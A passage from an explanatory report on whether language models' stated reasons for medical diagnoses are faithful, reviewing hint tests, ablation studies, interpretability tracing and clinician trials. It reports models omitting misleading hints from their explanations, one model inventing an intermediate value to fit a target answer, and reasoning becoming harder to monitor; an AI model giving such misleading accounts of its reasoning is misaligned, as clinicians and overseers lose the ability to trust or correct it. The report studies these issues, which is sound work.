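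MedOmni-45°, a medical benchmark that Ji and colleagues published in 2025, uses seven kinds of hint and scores a model's accuracy, its openness about misleading hints and its ability to resist them. According to Afolabi and colleagues, no model tested combined high accuracy with good results on the two safety measures.

A hint test is uninformative when the model ignores the hint. Afolabi and colleagues also tried a subtler cue, preceding each question with three worked examples whose correct answer was always option B. When the correct answer to the real question was not B, the models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned the position of the example answers, but it had no influence to report. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, expect models to ignore hints more often as they improve, until hint tests reveal little about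 the best ones. That had clearly not happened with explicit hints by the time of GPT-5, the model on which MAI-DxO now runs.

### Removing the findings that the reasons cite

Hint tests show that explanations can omit a planted cause, but not how often the stated reasons are wrong in an ordinary case. Researchers use ablation tests to measure that. Afolabi and colleagues ran the clinical ablation test that Jiang and colleagues found in their review. They had each model give up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question, then blacked out the quotations in the question one at a time. The answer changed for 10% of the steps with GPT-5, 11% with Gemini and 12% with Claude.

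The other 90% of the reasons may still have been true. One of the questions describes a baby boy with "recurrent bacterial infections", pale skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. When the researchers blacked out the quoted phrase, the models could still read the fact that the step had cited, because the next sentence said that he had been in hospital several times "due to his bacterial infections". Even without any mention of the infections, the silver hair and the blood cells might have been enough for the diagnosis, just as one positive test was enough for the patient who had two.

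Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them, which they take as a sign that many reasons had not led to the answer. They are comparing two rates. For GPT-5, a removal turned a correct answer into a wrong one 5% of the time and "rescued" a wrong answer 31% of the time. But GPT-5 had answered 92 questions correctly and only 8 incorrectly, so removals harmed about 4.6 answers (5% of 92) and rescued about 2.5 (31% of 8). Claude's rescue rate comes from 14 wrong answers and Gemini's from 11. Overall, the removals made all three models less accurate, as one would expect if at least some of the cited findings mattered.

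The 10% could also be too high, because a model's answer may change after any alteration to the question. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Compared to What?*, using 919 MedQA cases and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Changing the patient's gender altered 14.9% of the answers, and rewording a single sentence without changing its meaning altered 14.1%. The 14.9% on its own is therefore weak evidence of bias.

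Yang and colleagues then repeated part of an earlier study of how models respond to changes in a patient's gender and style of writing. They compared each change with a rewording of similar length, and only five of 120 statistical tests showed a significant difference. Asking the identical question several times was too weak a control, because 12 of the 14 effects that exceeded the variation from re-asking disappeared in the comparison with rewording. More extensive rewording also altered more answers. On one task, it altered 6% of answers when 5% of the words changed and 14% when 60% changed.

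The rewording figure for DeepSeek-R1 is higher than Afolabi and colleagues' figures for blacked-out findings. The models differ, so we can't subtract one figure from the other. But without a control of this kind, nobody can tell how many of the changes were caused by losing the finding. The 10% is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of faithful reasons.

### Are the reasons worse when the answer is right?

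Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models with 150 MedQA questions. Each model answered a question and named five clinical concepts as the basis for its answer. The researchers then removed each concept from the question in turn and asked again. They report that the answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts, although the paper's results for individual models average 25%.

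They call their most surprising result the "correctness paradox". When the answer was correct, 21.2% of the cited concepts were necessary, compared with 39.8% when it was wrong. They suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then justify them with plausible medical language. If so, clinicians should be especially wary of the reasons models give for correct diagnoses.

But the paradox could arise even in a model whose reasons were equally bad for every question. Imagine a model that completely ignores the concepts it cites:

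- On an easy question, it gives its usual answer 95% of the time and one alternative 5% of the time. Two runs will differ in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of cases.
- On a hard question, it gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. Two runs will differ in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of cases.

Removing a concept has no effect on this model, but the researcher has to rerun it to test this, and the answer may change by chance. Because of these chance changes, she would count 9.5% of the concepts as necessary on easy questions and 48% on hard ones. Most of the model's wrong answers come from hard questions, so its reasons would appear more faithful when it was wrong.

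Redundant evidence, which is common in easy exam questions, also distorts the score, lowering it even if the model used every finding it cited.

Other results in the study fit this account. Bolla and colleagues asked every question ten times, and the more often a model repeated its answer, the fewer of its cited concepts were necessary (a rank correlation of −0.47). They take this to mean that a stable answer may reflect a stable shortcut, but the same pattern would also be expected if unstable answers were inflating the scores. The share of necessary concepts also rose with difficulty. For MiniMax-M2.5, it was 3.5% on easy questions and 38.2% on hard ones.

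The study does not correct for instability, although it contains some of the data to do so. It acknowledges that redundant cues can distort the score. It also reports how often the answer changed when the researchers reworded the question:

| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 14% |
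| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |

For three of the models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept named as important in the model's explanation. This comparison slightly favours rewording, because the researchers reworded the whole question but removed only one concept at a time, and larger edits tend to change more answers. Removal still had clearly more effect for three other models, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, so some of the concepts in their explanations probably did affect their answers.

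The paper's worked example shows how chance can affect the score. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, in a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, and listed "DiGeorge syndrome" among its five concepts. Bolla and colleagues count that concept as necessary because the answer changed when they removed it. But DiGeorge syndrome is the model's conclusion, and it does not appear in the case as printed. If there was nothing to remove, the answer changed only because they asked the model again. One of three rewordings of the same question also changed the answer.

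The paradox is therefore unproven. To test it, researchers would have to subtract, for each question, the changes that occur when nothing is removed, and then see whether correct answers still scored lower.

Bolla and colleagues also examined second opinions by comparing the models in pairs. The models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited, a gap the researchers call a "consensus illusion". However, when one model answered the same question repeatedly, its own lists of concepts overlapped by only about 7% on average, about as little as the lists from two different models. Either the models choose different findings on each run, or the comparison treats different wordings of a finding as different concepts. Until researchers know which, they cannot conclude much from the overlap between two models.

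### Changing the reasons themselves

None of these removals alters the stated reasoning. Xu and colleagues tested its influence directly. They had 14 models write out their reasons for answers to medical exam questions, then removed the answer and damaged the text by cutting the second half, deleting a step, replacing a decisive word, adding an irrelevant sentence or swapping two steps. Each model then continued from the damaged text and gave an answer.

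The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original score. Nine of the models also answered both with and without written reasoning. The median difference in accuracy was 0.4 percentage points in favour of answering directly.

So on these questions the stated reasons seem to have had little effect on the answers. But the models still had the full question and could have worked out the answer again when the reasons no longer made sense. The question and the reasons may each have been enough to produce the answer, like the two positive tests. The exam format probably matters too, since a model can often recognise the right option without the several steps of reasoning that a difficult hospital case may need.

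Xu and colleagues also changed clinical details in the questions to see whether the stated reasons would change too. When they replaced "acute" with "chronic" in a question asking for a drug that prevents acute mountain sickness, the model Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same drug. Other edits turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever" or changed an adult patient to a child.

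In 72.9% of such cases across 11 models, the model kept its answer and gave reasons that did not mention the new detail. Two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions and thought the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. Keeping the answer was therefore usually reasonable, and a faithful explanation can leave out a detail that made no difference to the answer. Xu and colleagues think the explanation should mention the change anyway.

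The cases in which the answer changed are more worrying. They make up about 19.5% of the total, and the stated reasons included the new detail in only about one in seven of them. The rewording experiments suggest that some of these answers would have changed after any edit. For the rest, the change in the question affected the answer but did not appear in the explanation. Most of the 11 models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and larger ones may do better. Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but kept only their answers to the altered questions, not their reasons.

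When a model's reasoning has been damaged, usually nobody can say which answer should follow from it. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from the intermediate steps, so every edit has one correct result. The Centor score would suit this design. A model could note which of the four signs a patient has and then give the total. If a researcher changed "fever: yes" to "fever: no" in the notes, the total should fall by exactly one. If the total stayed the same, the model would not have based it on the notes. Most diagnoses have no such rule, so the method can test only a small part of what a diagnostic programme does.

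### Using the reasons to predict the next answer

Explanations do better when researchers ask whether they are useful for predicting a model's behaviour. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their test measures what Hatherley and colleagues call functional understanding, and works in four steps:

1. A model reads a short description of a person and answers a yes/no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease. It also explains its answer.
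2. The researchers pick a second real person from the same dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age and chest pain during exercise.
3. Another language model, the predictor, guesses how the first model will answer for the second person. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers for the second person, which shows whether the guesses were right.

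For example, a model might output that a 45-year-old man does not have heart disease, and give as the main reason that he has no chest pain during exercise. A predictor given this explanation should predict a different answer for a second patient, also 45, who does have such pain. If the model's answer stays the same, the explanation was misleading.

The score compares the improvement with the largest improvement possible:

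(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 75% of the time without explanations and 83% with them, the score is 0.08 / 0.25 = 32%, meaning that the explanations eliminated about a third of its mistakes. A score of 100% would mean perfect prediction with explanations, and a negative score would mean that the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

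All 18 models had positive scores, from 11.0% to 36.5%, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The gain in plain accuracy was between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Three of the seven datasets were medical, and the average score was highest for predicting diabetes (42.8%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6.0%). On some datasets, some models' explanations did not help at all.

Mayne and colleagues used five predictors and called an explanation "highly misleading" if it led all five to the wrong guess. This happened in 6.4% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest model. In the breast cancer data, highly misleading explanations were nearly twice as likely when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. Part of the problem is that models answer inconsistently, so even a perfect explanation would not allow every answer to be predicted. The researchers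 estimated that the highest possible score for one model, Qwen3-32B, was 77.8%. It scored 35.6%, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

The positive scores do not show that models have much insight into their own calculations. When Mayne and colleagues repeated the test with explanations from a different company's model that had given the same answer, those explanations were almost as useful. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with a model's own explanation and 31.7% with another model's, and the difference was smaller for the other four families. Another model that had seen only the case and the answer could therefore provide about nine tenths of the benefit. A plausible medical argument helps to predict the answers of a model that usually responds to plausible medical features. The small remaining difference is some evidence that models can report things about themselves that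 another model can't infer.

Whatever the source of the benefit, the explanations help a clinician who wants to know what a programme would do with a slightly different patient. But the test did not check whether explanations disclose shortcuts, because the case descriptions contained ordinary features such as age, chest pain and tumour size, and no planted hints. Explanations can improve predictions on such cases and still omit a hint that decides the answer in other cases, so these results are compatible with those of Afolabi and colleagues.

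In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton and colleagues had a second language model write realistic variants of a question, each with one concept changed, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each concept affected the answers. Researchers can then check the concepts in the explanation against those estimates. Replacing a finding avoids the obvious gap that deleting it leaves. Mayne and colleagues object that changing one concept at a time misses interactions between concepts. When they applied the method to the breast cancer data, it also produced patients whose details were medically inconsistent. Their own method avoids that problem by using real people from the dataset, but this limits the researchers to the combinations it contains.

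### Newer models and real records

Most of the evidence on stated reasoning in medicine comes from exam questions. Mayne and colleagues used data on real patients, but only a handful of features from datasets of the late 1980s, which they turned into sentences. Jiang and colleagues found no test of faithfulness that used free-text answers about long patient records. Results could differ for such records because, unlike exam questions, they repeat the same finding in many places, contain other doctors' opinions, and include old entries that later ones have corrected.

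The studies also don't cover the latest models. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are among the most recent they tested, and all have successors. The stated reasoning of newer versions may not be more faithful. Mayne and colleagues found that scores rose with size among small models but showed no clear trend among commercial ones. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning is harder to monitor.

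### An experiment that would settle it

A convincing experiment would combine the controlled cause of a hint test with ablation on real records. It would need anonymised hospital records with confirmed diagnoses, and a model that gives its diagnosis and reasons in its own words. For each record, the researchers would:

1. run the model many times on the unchanged record, to see how often it gives each diagnosis;
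2. remove the findings that its reasons name, everywhere they occur, both singly and in groups that support the same conclusion;
3. remove findings of similar length that its reasons do not name, and separately reword passages of similar length;
4. add a misleading cue, such as a wrong provisional diagnosis in a referral letter, and check whether the reasons mention it whenever it changes the diagnosis.

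Clinicians would have to confirm that the altered records still made sense. If the diagnosis changed, they would also have to rule out that the model was responding correctly to missing information about something its stated reasons were never meant to cover.

Suppose a model diagnoses pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, in 90% of runs on one record, and gives a swollen calf and a recent long flight as its reasons. When the record is reworded, the figure is 87%. If removing the calf and the flight from the record lowers the figure to 40%, while removing other findings leaves it at 85%, the reasons named what mattered. If removing the calf and the flight leaves it at 85%, but removing a radiologist's remark that the reasons never mention lowers it to 40%, the reasons left out what mattered. Over several hundred records, the researchers could report how often each result occurs and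 how often the model discloses the misleading cue. They would need separate figures for each model, since *Lie to Me* found a 50-percentage-point difference in disclosure between the most and least open of the 12 models it tested.

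## Whether examining a model's internal workings gives a more faithful account

Hint tests and ablation tests examine a language model from the outside, by changing the case description and comparing the answers. Anyone who has the model's files can also record the numbers it calculates while it processes a case. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent and how they lead to the answer, which would give an explanation that does not rely on the model's own description of its reasons. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Patil, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) argues that medicine needs this understanding before it can regard language models as legitimate in clinical practice.

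### Finding a concept and suppressing it

Individual numbers inside a language model seldom have a single meaning, because the same artificial neuron can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of entries from a long dictionary:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here x is the internal state at one point in the text and b is a fixed starting value. Each d is a dictionary entry, and each a measures how active that entry is. Training keeps nearly all the a's at zero, so only a few entries are active at once, and some entries represent a recognisable concept, such as pregnancy. Researchers label an entry by reading the passages in which it is most active. They suppress a concept by lowering its entry's a while the model is running.

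Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a related method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, chose particular words:

1. They trained a replacement model with 30 million dictionary entries to imitate the layers that do most of the original's calculation.
2. For a given text, they calculated how strongly each active concept raised or lowered the others and the next word. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram with concepts as points and their effects as arrows.
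3. They deleted the weak connections and grouped related concepts by hand.
4. They suppressed a group of concepts in the original model and checked whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

The last step is necessary because the graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original. For example, Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contained an intermediate concept for Texas. When the researchers replaced it with the concept for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

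### The pregnant patient

In the main medical example, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. Claude had to name the one other symptom a clinician should ask about, and it proposed visual disturbances. Its other likely answer was protein in the urine.

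Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The case description does not contain the word, but concepts for pre-eclampsia were active inside the model before it wrote its answer. Pregnancy contributed most to them, followed by blood pressure and then the other findings. Concepts for gallbladder and bile-duct disease, an alternative diagnosis, were also active.

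When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the pre-eclampsia concepts, the concepts for its symptoms became inactive too. The model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder inflammation, the other diagnosis in the graph. This is stronger evidence than a change of answer alone, since a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce a symptom of that diagnosis.

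After proposing the question, Claude wrote that the case strongly suggested pre-eclampsia. Its stated reasoning therefore included the diagnosis that had led to the question, but not how much more some findings had counted than others.

The tracing was less conclusive for a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. Claude proposed asking about chest pain and wrote a sensible paragraph about distinguishing a heart attack from other heart conditions. But in the graph, the heart attack concepts received only weak input from his symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had compared the diagnoses.

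In a non-medical example, tracing a model's internal steps showed directly that its explanation was unfaithful. The model had worked backwards from a target answer, making up an intermediate value that would lead to it. With hint tests, researchers can only infer this kind of reasoning from changes in the answer.

### What the tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account of the model's workings for about a quarter of the texts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they warn that even these accounts capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The medical cases were also simple, with textbook symptoms.

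The graphs do not explain the model's attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier words to later ones. For a long hospital record, a graph might contain the concept "penicillin allergy" without showing why the model used an old entry instead of its correction. Anything the replacement model fails to reproduce appears in the graph as an error term with no meaning.

Suppression has the same difficulty with redundancy as other ablation tests. In the Dallas example, the graph also contained a route from Dallas to Austin that did not pass through Texas. If either route had been enough on its own, suppressing one would have left the answer unchanged. In some experiments, the researchers also had to alter concepts far beyond their normal level of activity to see an interesting effect, which they took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

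### Radiology and pathology models

Since then, researchers have applied similar methods to models built for medicine. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) examined MAIRA-2, which drafts reports on chest X-rays. Their autoencoder had 16,384 entries. GPT-4o described nearly every entry, and a language model then used each description to predict where the entry would be active in new examples. These predictions are scored from 0 to 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5.

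Only 288 entries (1.8%) scored above 0.75, while 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. The clear ones included medically specific concepts, such as the placement or removal of a chest tube. One of the others was the use of the word "however" before a possible problem. GPT-4o was given only text, so it may have missed concepts visible in the X-rays.

Bouzid and colleagues then strengthened some of the clearest concepts in 7,906 cases and compared the reports before and after. Even for the best concept, the report changed as intended and in no other way in 11.3% of cases. Across all the concepts, the report did not change in about 35% of cases. Strengthening a concept labelled "immediate notification of findings by telephone" made the model report a collapsed lung and fluid around the left lung, neither of which was in its original report.

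Some of these failures may be harmless. For example, strengthening the concept for fluid around the lungs should change nothing if the report already mentions fluid on both sides. Some of the scores may also be wrong, because a language model judged the changes. But in the telephone example, the concept affected findings that its label did not mention, which is a reason not to show clinicians such labels.

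*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) offers a partial explanation for such results by distinguishing entries that mainly respond to the input from entries that mainly affect the output. An entry might be labelled "fever" because it is active whenever a record mentions fever, yet have no influence on the diagnosis. The dictionaries also learn different entries when researchers retrain them on the same data, a known fault listed in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026). Two engineers could therefore explain the same programme using different concepts.

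Results for image models look better, although they measure something else. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), ten entries preserved 87.8% of performance on later tasks. A language model checked whether each entry represented a single concept, so the 87.8% figure does not show that doctors would recognise the entries.

Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) did involve doctors in *SCALE*. They study classifiers that examine a tissue slide as thousands of small square tiles. Their method selects the tiles that the classifier weights most heavily and shifts the internal description of each towards a concept, such as the irregular glands of bowel cancer. An image generator then draws matching tissue, and the classifier examines the new slide. In one test, the average probability of a tumour rose from about 2% to 72% after roughly 50 edited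 tiles, and to 99% after about 140.

Six pathologists assessed 30 cases, two to each case, without knowing which method had produced which image. In 55 of the 60 assessments, they rated the new tissue more realistic than the images from two simpler methods. In 58 of the 60, they thought it looked more like the intended class than the original did. The second comparison was not very demanding, because the original belonged to a different class.

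The experiment shows which changes in the tissue would alter the classifier's output. It is weaker evidence about which property of the tissue mattered, because the generator may have altered colour or texture along with the glands. Qin and colleagues also found that changing a single dictionary entry often produced unwanted changes or visible faults in the image, so they changed many entries at once by shifting each tile towards the whole profile of typical examples.

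### What a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of which internal representations a model can report. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which internal activity tends to make the model produce it, immediately or later, averaged over a thousand texts. They can then translate the model's internal state at any point into a ranked list of words it is disposed to say.

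For a typical concept in Claude Sonnet 4.5, this reportable part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the model's representation, but it largely determined what the model reported. The researchers asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. When they replaced only the reportable part with that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the other 93% or so had this effect in only 5% of trials.

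The part of its internal activity that the model can report also affects some of the reasoning it doesn't write out. The model answered eight when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal activity, it answered six. Across 50 questions of this type, these swaps produced the expected answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5.

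Other tasks do not rely on the part of the model's processing that it can report. In one experiment, researchers swapped the reportable concept "Spanish" for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, because its report and its behaviour depended on different representations of the same fact.

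A diagnostic programme could give an unfaithful explanation in the same way, even if it had no tendency to conceal its reasons. If the deciding finding influenced the diagnosis through the unreportable part of the model, the model's explanation would draw on something else. Nobody knows how often this happens in diagnosis, and Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict which tasks will bypass the reportable part.

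They found that suppressing the ten most active reportable concepts at each point in the text hardly affected scores on a general multiple-choice exam. If medical exams are similar, this could help explain why damaging a model's written reasons had so little effect on its exam answers. The same suppression severely impaired performance on questions that required several unspoken steps. It harmed performance on mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working, which suggests that the written steps helped produce the answer. Stated reasons may therefore be more closely connected to the answer in a difficult case than in an exam question that the model can answer from recall.

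The method can also reveal something the model leaves out of its answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results, it did not mention them in its reply, but "fake" and "injection" were among its top internal words as it read them. An auditor could use the same method to look for signs that a model had adopted a colleague's provisional diagnosis without acknowledging it.

But the output is still a list of words, some of which make no sense to the researchers. The method also handles only concepts whose name is a single piece of text, so "pulmonary embolism" would appear as separate parts at best. If "fever" and "travel" both appeared in the malaria example, a doctor could not tell whether the model had combined them.

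### From a graph to a sentence

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph when the method works, and longer to verify it. Each graph explains why the model chose a single word or word fragment. If the success rate of one in four held for hospital cases, a clinic with 20 patients would get satisfactory accounts for about five. The word lists are much quicker to produce, because they require only one extra calculation per layer. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which a hospital that rents a commercial programme normally lacks.

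Someone would then have to shorten the result. For the pregnant patient, the screen might read, "Pregnancy and high blood pressure suggested pre-eclampsia, so ask about visual disturbances." The first half of that sentence names the strongest inputs, and the suppression test supports the second half. But the summary leaves out gallbladder disease, which a clinician might want to rule out. Lindsey and colleagues describe their own simplified diagrams as subjective, and a one-sentence summary omits even more. If a language model labelled the concepts and wrote the summary, it could also make them sound more medically sensible than they were.

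For some questions, a clinician would learn as much from an ablation test. She could delete the pregnancy from the description, rerun the case and see whether the programme still proposed asking about vision. The test takes seconds and needs no labels. It would not directly show that the model's two candidate diagnoses were pre-eclampsia and gallbladder disease, but she could ask the model for its alternatives and test those too.

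The clinical value of these accounts remains unproven. The pathologists in the study by Qin and colleagues judged the quality of images but did not make diagnoses with and without the images. A trial would have to include cases the classifier got wrong and measure whether the edited slides helped pathologists notice the errors.

### Uses for developers and auditors

Developers can already use these methods, because they have access to the model and time to test what they find. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) uses concepts from an autoencoder while training clinical risk models, to stop them from relying on meaningless documentation habits, a type of shortcut. *PSF-Med* (2026) applies an autoencoder to MedGemma, Google's medical model, to study why its answers change when someone rewords a question.

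The dictionary entries, like the heat maps in the COVID-19 audit, only have to give developers something to test. If an entry labelled "copied from an earlier note" is active whenever a model predicts a high risk, developers can suppress it, then remove the copied passages from real records, and check whether the predicted risk falls in both cases. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss an important part of the calculation, so a search that finds no problem should only slightly increase confidence in a model.

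## Whether explanations help clinicians catch a wrong diagnosis

Developers and auditors can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it. A clinician usually has only the output and the explanation to go on when deciding during a consultation whether to accept the diagnosis. Supporters of explanations hope they will help her accept more of the right diagnoses and fewer of the wrong ones. But an explanation could also make her more likely to accept any diagnosis, and a study that measures only her overall accuracy may not detect this.

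### More correct diagnoses, fewer caught errors

Suppose a programme answers a yes/no question, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, and is right in 850 of 1,000 cases. With only two possible answers, a clinician who rejects a wrong output always ends up with the right one. Without explanations, clinicians accept 90% of the right outputs and 50% of the wrong ones. The developers then add persuasive explanations, and the clinicians accept 96% and 76%:

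| | Without explanations | With persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 765 of 850 | 816 of 850 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 75 of 150 | 36 of 150 |
| Correct final diagnoses | 840 of 1,000 | 852 of 1,000 |

A trial would report that explanations raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, even though clinicians catch fewer than half as many errors with explanations as without them. The programme alone would have been right 850 times, so the clinicians' supervision adds almost nothing.

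Now suppose the hospital installs the programme at a second site with older X-ray machines, where it is right in only 600 of 1,000 cases. If clinicians there accept right and wrong outputs at the same rates, they reach 740 correct diagnoses without explanations and 672 with them. When the programme is right in a share *p* of cases, the explanations change the share of correct diagnoses by:

0.06 × p − 0.26 × (1 − p)

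This is positive only if *p* is above about 0.81. A trial at the first site would therefore show a benefit from explanations that do harm at the second site.

If explanations instead helped clinicians catch errors, clinicians might still accept 90% of right outputs but only 30% of wrong ones. They would then catch 105 errors at the first site. Correct diagnoses would reach 870 there and 820 at the second site. To tell these cases apart, a trial has to report separately how often clinicians accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones (over-reliance).

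### The trials

Most trials use old cases with known diagnoses. They compare clinicians who see only the programme's output with clinicians who also see an explanation, or test the same clinicians in both situations.

Four of the main trials used X-rays or other scans. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, included models they had deliberately biased. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, compared written explanations with heat maps. Senoner and colleagues (2024) tested heat maps in a trial that Hatherley and colleagues cite in defence of post-hoc explanations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave radiologists a language model's advice in several formats.

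Three trials used pictures of skin. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested lay people and primary care physicians. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) and *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) studied how doctors distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles.

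He, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied insulin dosing, a treatment decision, in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. Their trial is relevant because they also gave clinicians deliberately scrambled explanations.

The results below compare an output with an explanation to an output without one. A dash stands where there is no comparable figure.

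| Trial | Participants and task | Explanation | All cases | Programme right | Programme wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians; cause of respiratory failure | Heat map | – | Accuracy +1.5 points (normal model) | Accuracy +2.3 points, not significant (biased model) |
| Kayser and colleagues | 85 doctors and medical students; findings on chest X-rays | Written text | No significant difference | – | 10% likelier to accept, if the text was factually good |
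| Senoner and colleagues | Radiologists; lung lesions on chest X-rays | Heat map | Performance +4.7 points | – | – |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists; diagnosis from scans | Step-by-step reasoning | Accuracy +7.2 points | Accepted 91–94%, against 81–90% | Accepted 30%, against 25–31% |
| Xu and colleagues | 623 lay people; melanoma or mole | Written text | Accuracy +2.9 points | Accuracy +4.8 points | Accuracy −6.5 points |
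| Xu and colleagues | 153 primary care physicians; naming a skin disease | Written text | Accuracy −8.1 points, not significant | – | Little change either way |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | 116 clinicians; melanoma or mole | Named signs, marked on the image | Accuracy +0.9 points, not significant | – | Accepted 68%, against 63%, not significant |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | 76 dermatologists; melanoma or mole | Named signs, marked on the image | Accuracy +2.8 points | – | – |
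| He and colleagues | 8 clinicians; insulin dose | Ranked findings and pairs of findings | Error 0.89 units, against 1.01, not significant | – | – |

The last column matters most for catching errors, and it has the weakest evidence. A programme good enough to test makes few mistakes, so each participant sees only a few wrong outputs. The lay people in the skin study saw two each. By the usual statistical formula, a trial needs nearly 400 wrong outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in their acceptance from 50% to 40%. It needs more if the same clinicians judge many cases, because their judgements are not independent.

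### Deliberately biased models

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a programme that relies on a shortcut. Clinicians reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. On their own, they were right 73% of the time. A normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it included heat maps as explanations.

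The biased models made systematic mistakes; one gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. They lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. This small improvement could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

The heat maps for the biased models highlighted parts of the X-ray that had little to do with the diagnosis. A suspicious reader might have noticed the fault, but few participants seem to have done so, and about two thirds did not know that AI models could be biased in this systematic way. Similarly, a heat map that highlighted the spatula in the throat photograph would help only a clinician who understood that the programme might be using it. Otherwise, she might assume that the map was slightly inaccurate and the diagnosis was sound.

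### Fluent text and wrong diagnoses

To compare types of explanation, Kayser and colleagues had 85 participants each examine 80 chest X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: no explanation, a heat map, a written text, or both. The participants believed they were using four different programmes, but all four used the same image classifier, which suggested one finding for each X-ray and was right 70% of the time. A language component wrote the text by taking the classifier's finding and describing evidence for it, in the style of the radiology reports in its training data.

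Across all the X-rays, accuracy was about the same in the four conditions. But when the suggested finding was wrong, participants who read only the text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw a heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. The text also made participants more likely to accept a correct finding when the explanation was poor. Overall, the text made them agree with the programme more often (67.3% of the time, against an average of 63.8% in the other conditions) without making them better at telling correct findings from wrong ones.

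Three expert radiologists had also rated how factually correct every explanation was. This made it possible to examine four combinations:

- **Right finding, good explanation.** The explanation supports a diagnosis that the participant should accept.
- **Right finding, poor explanation.** The participant may reject a correct diagnosis because the reasons look wrong.
- **Wrong finding, poor explanation.** The bad reasons can alert the participant to the mistake.
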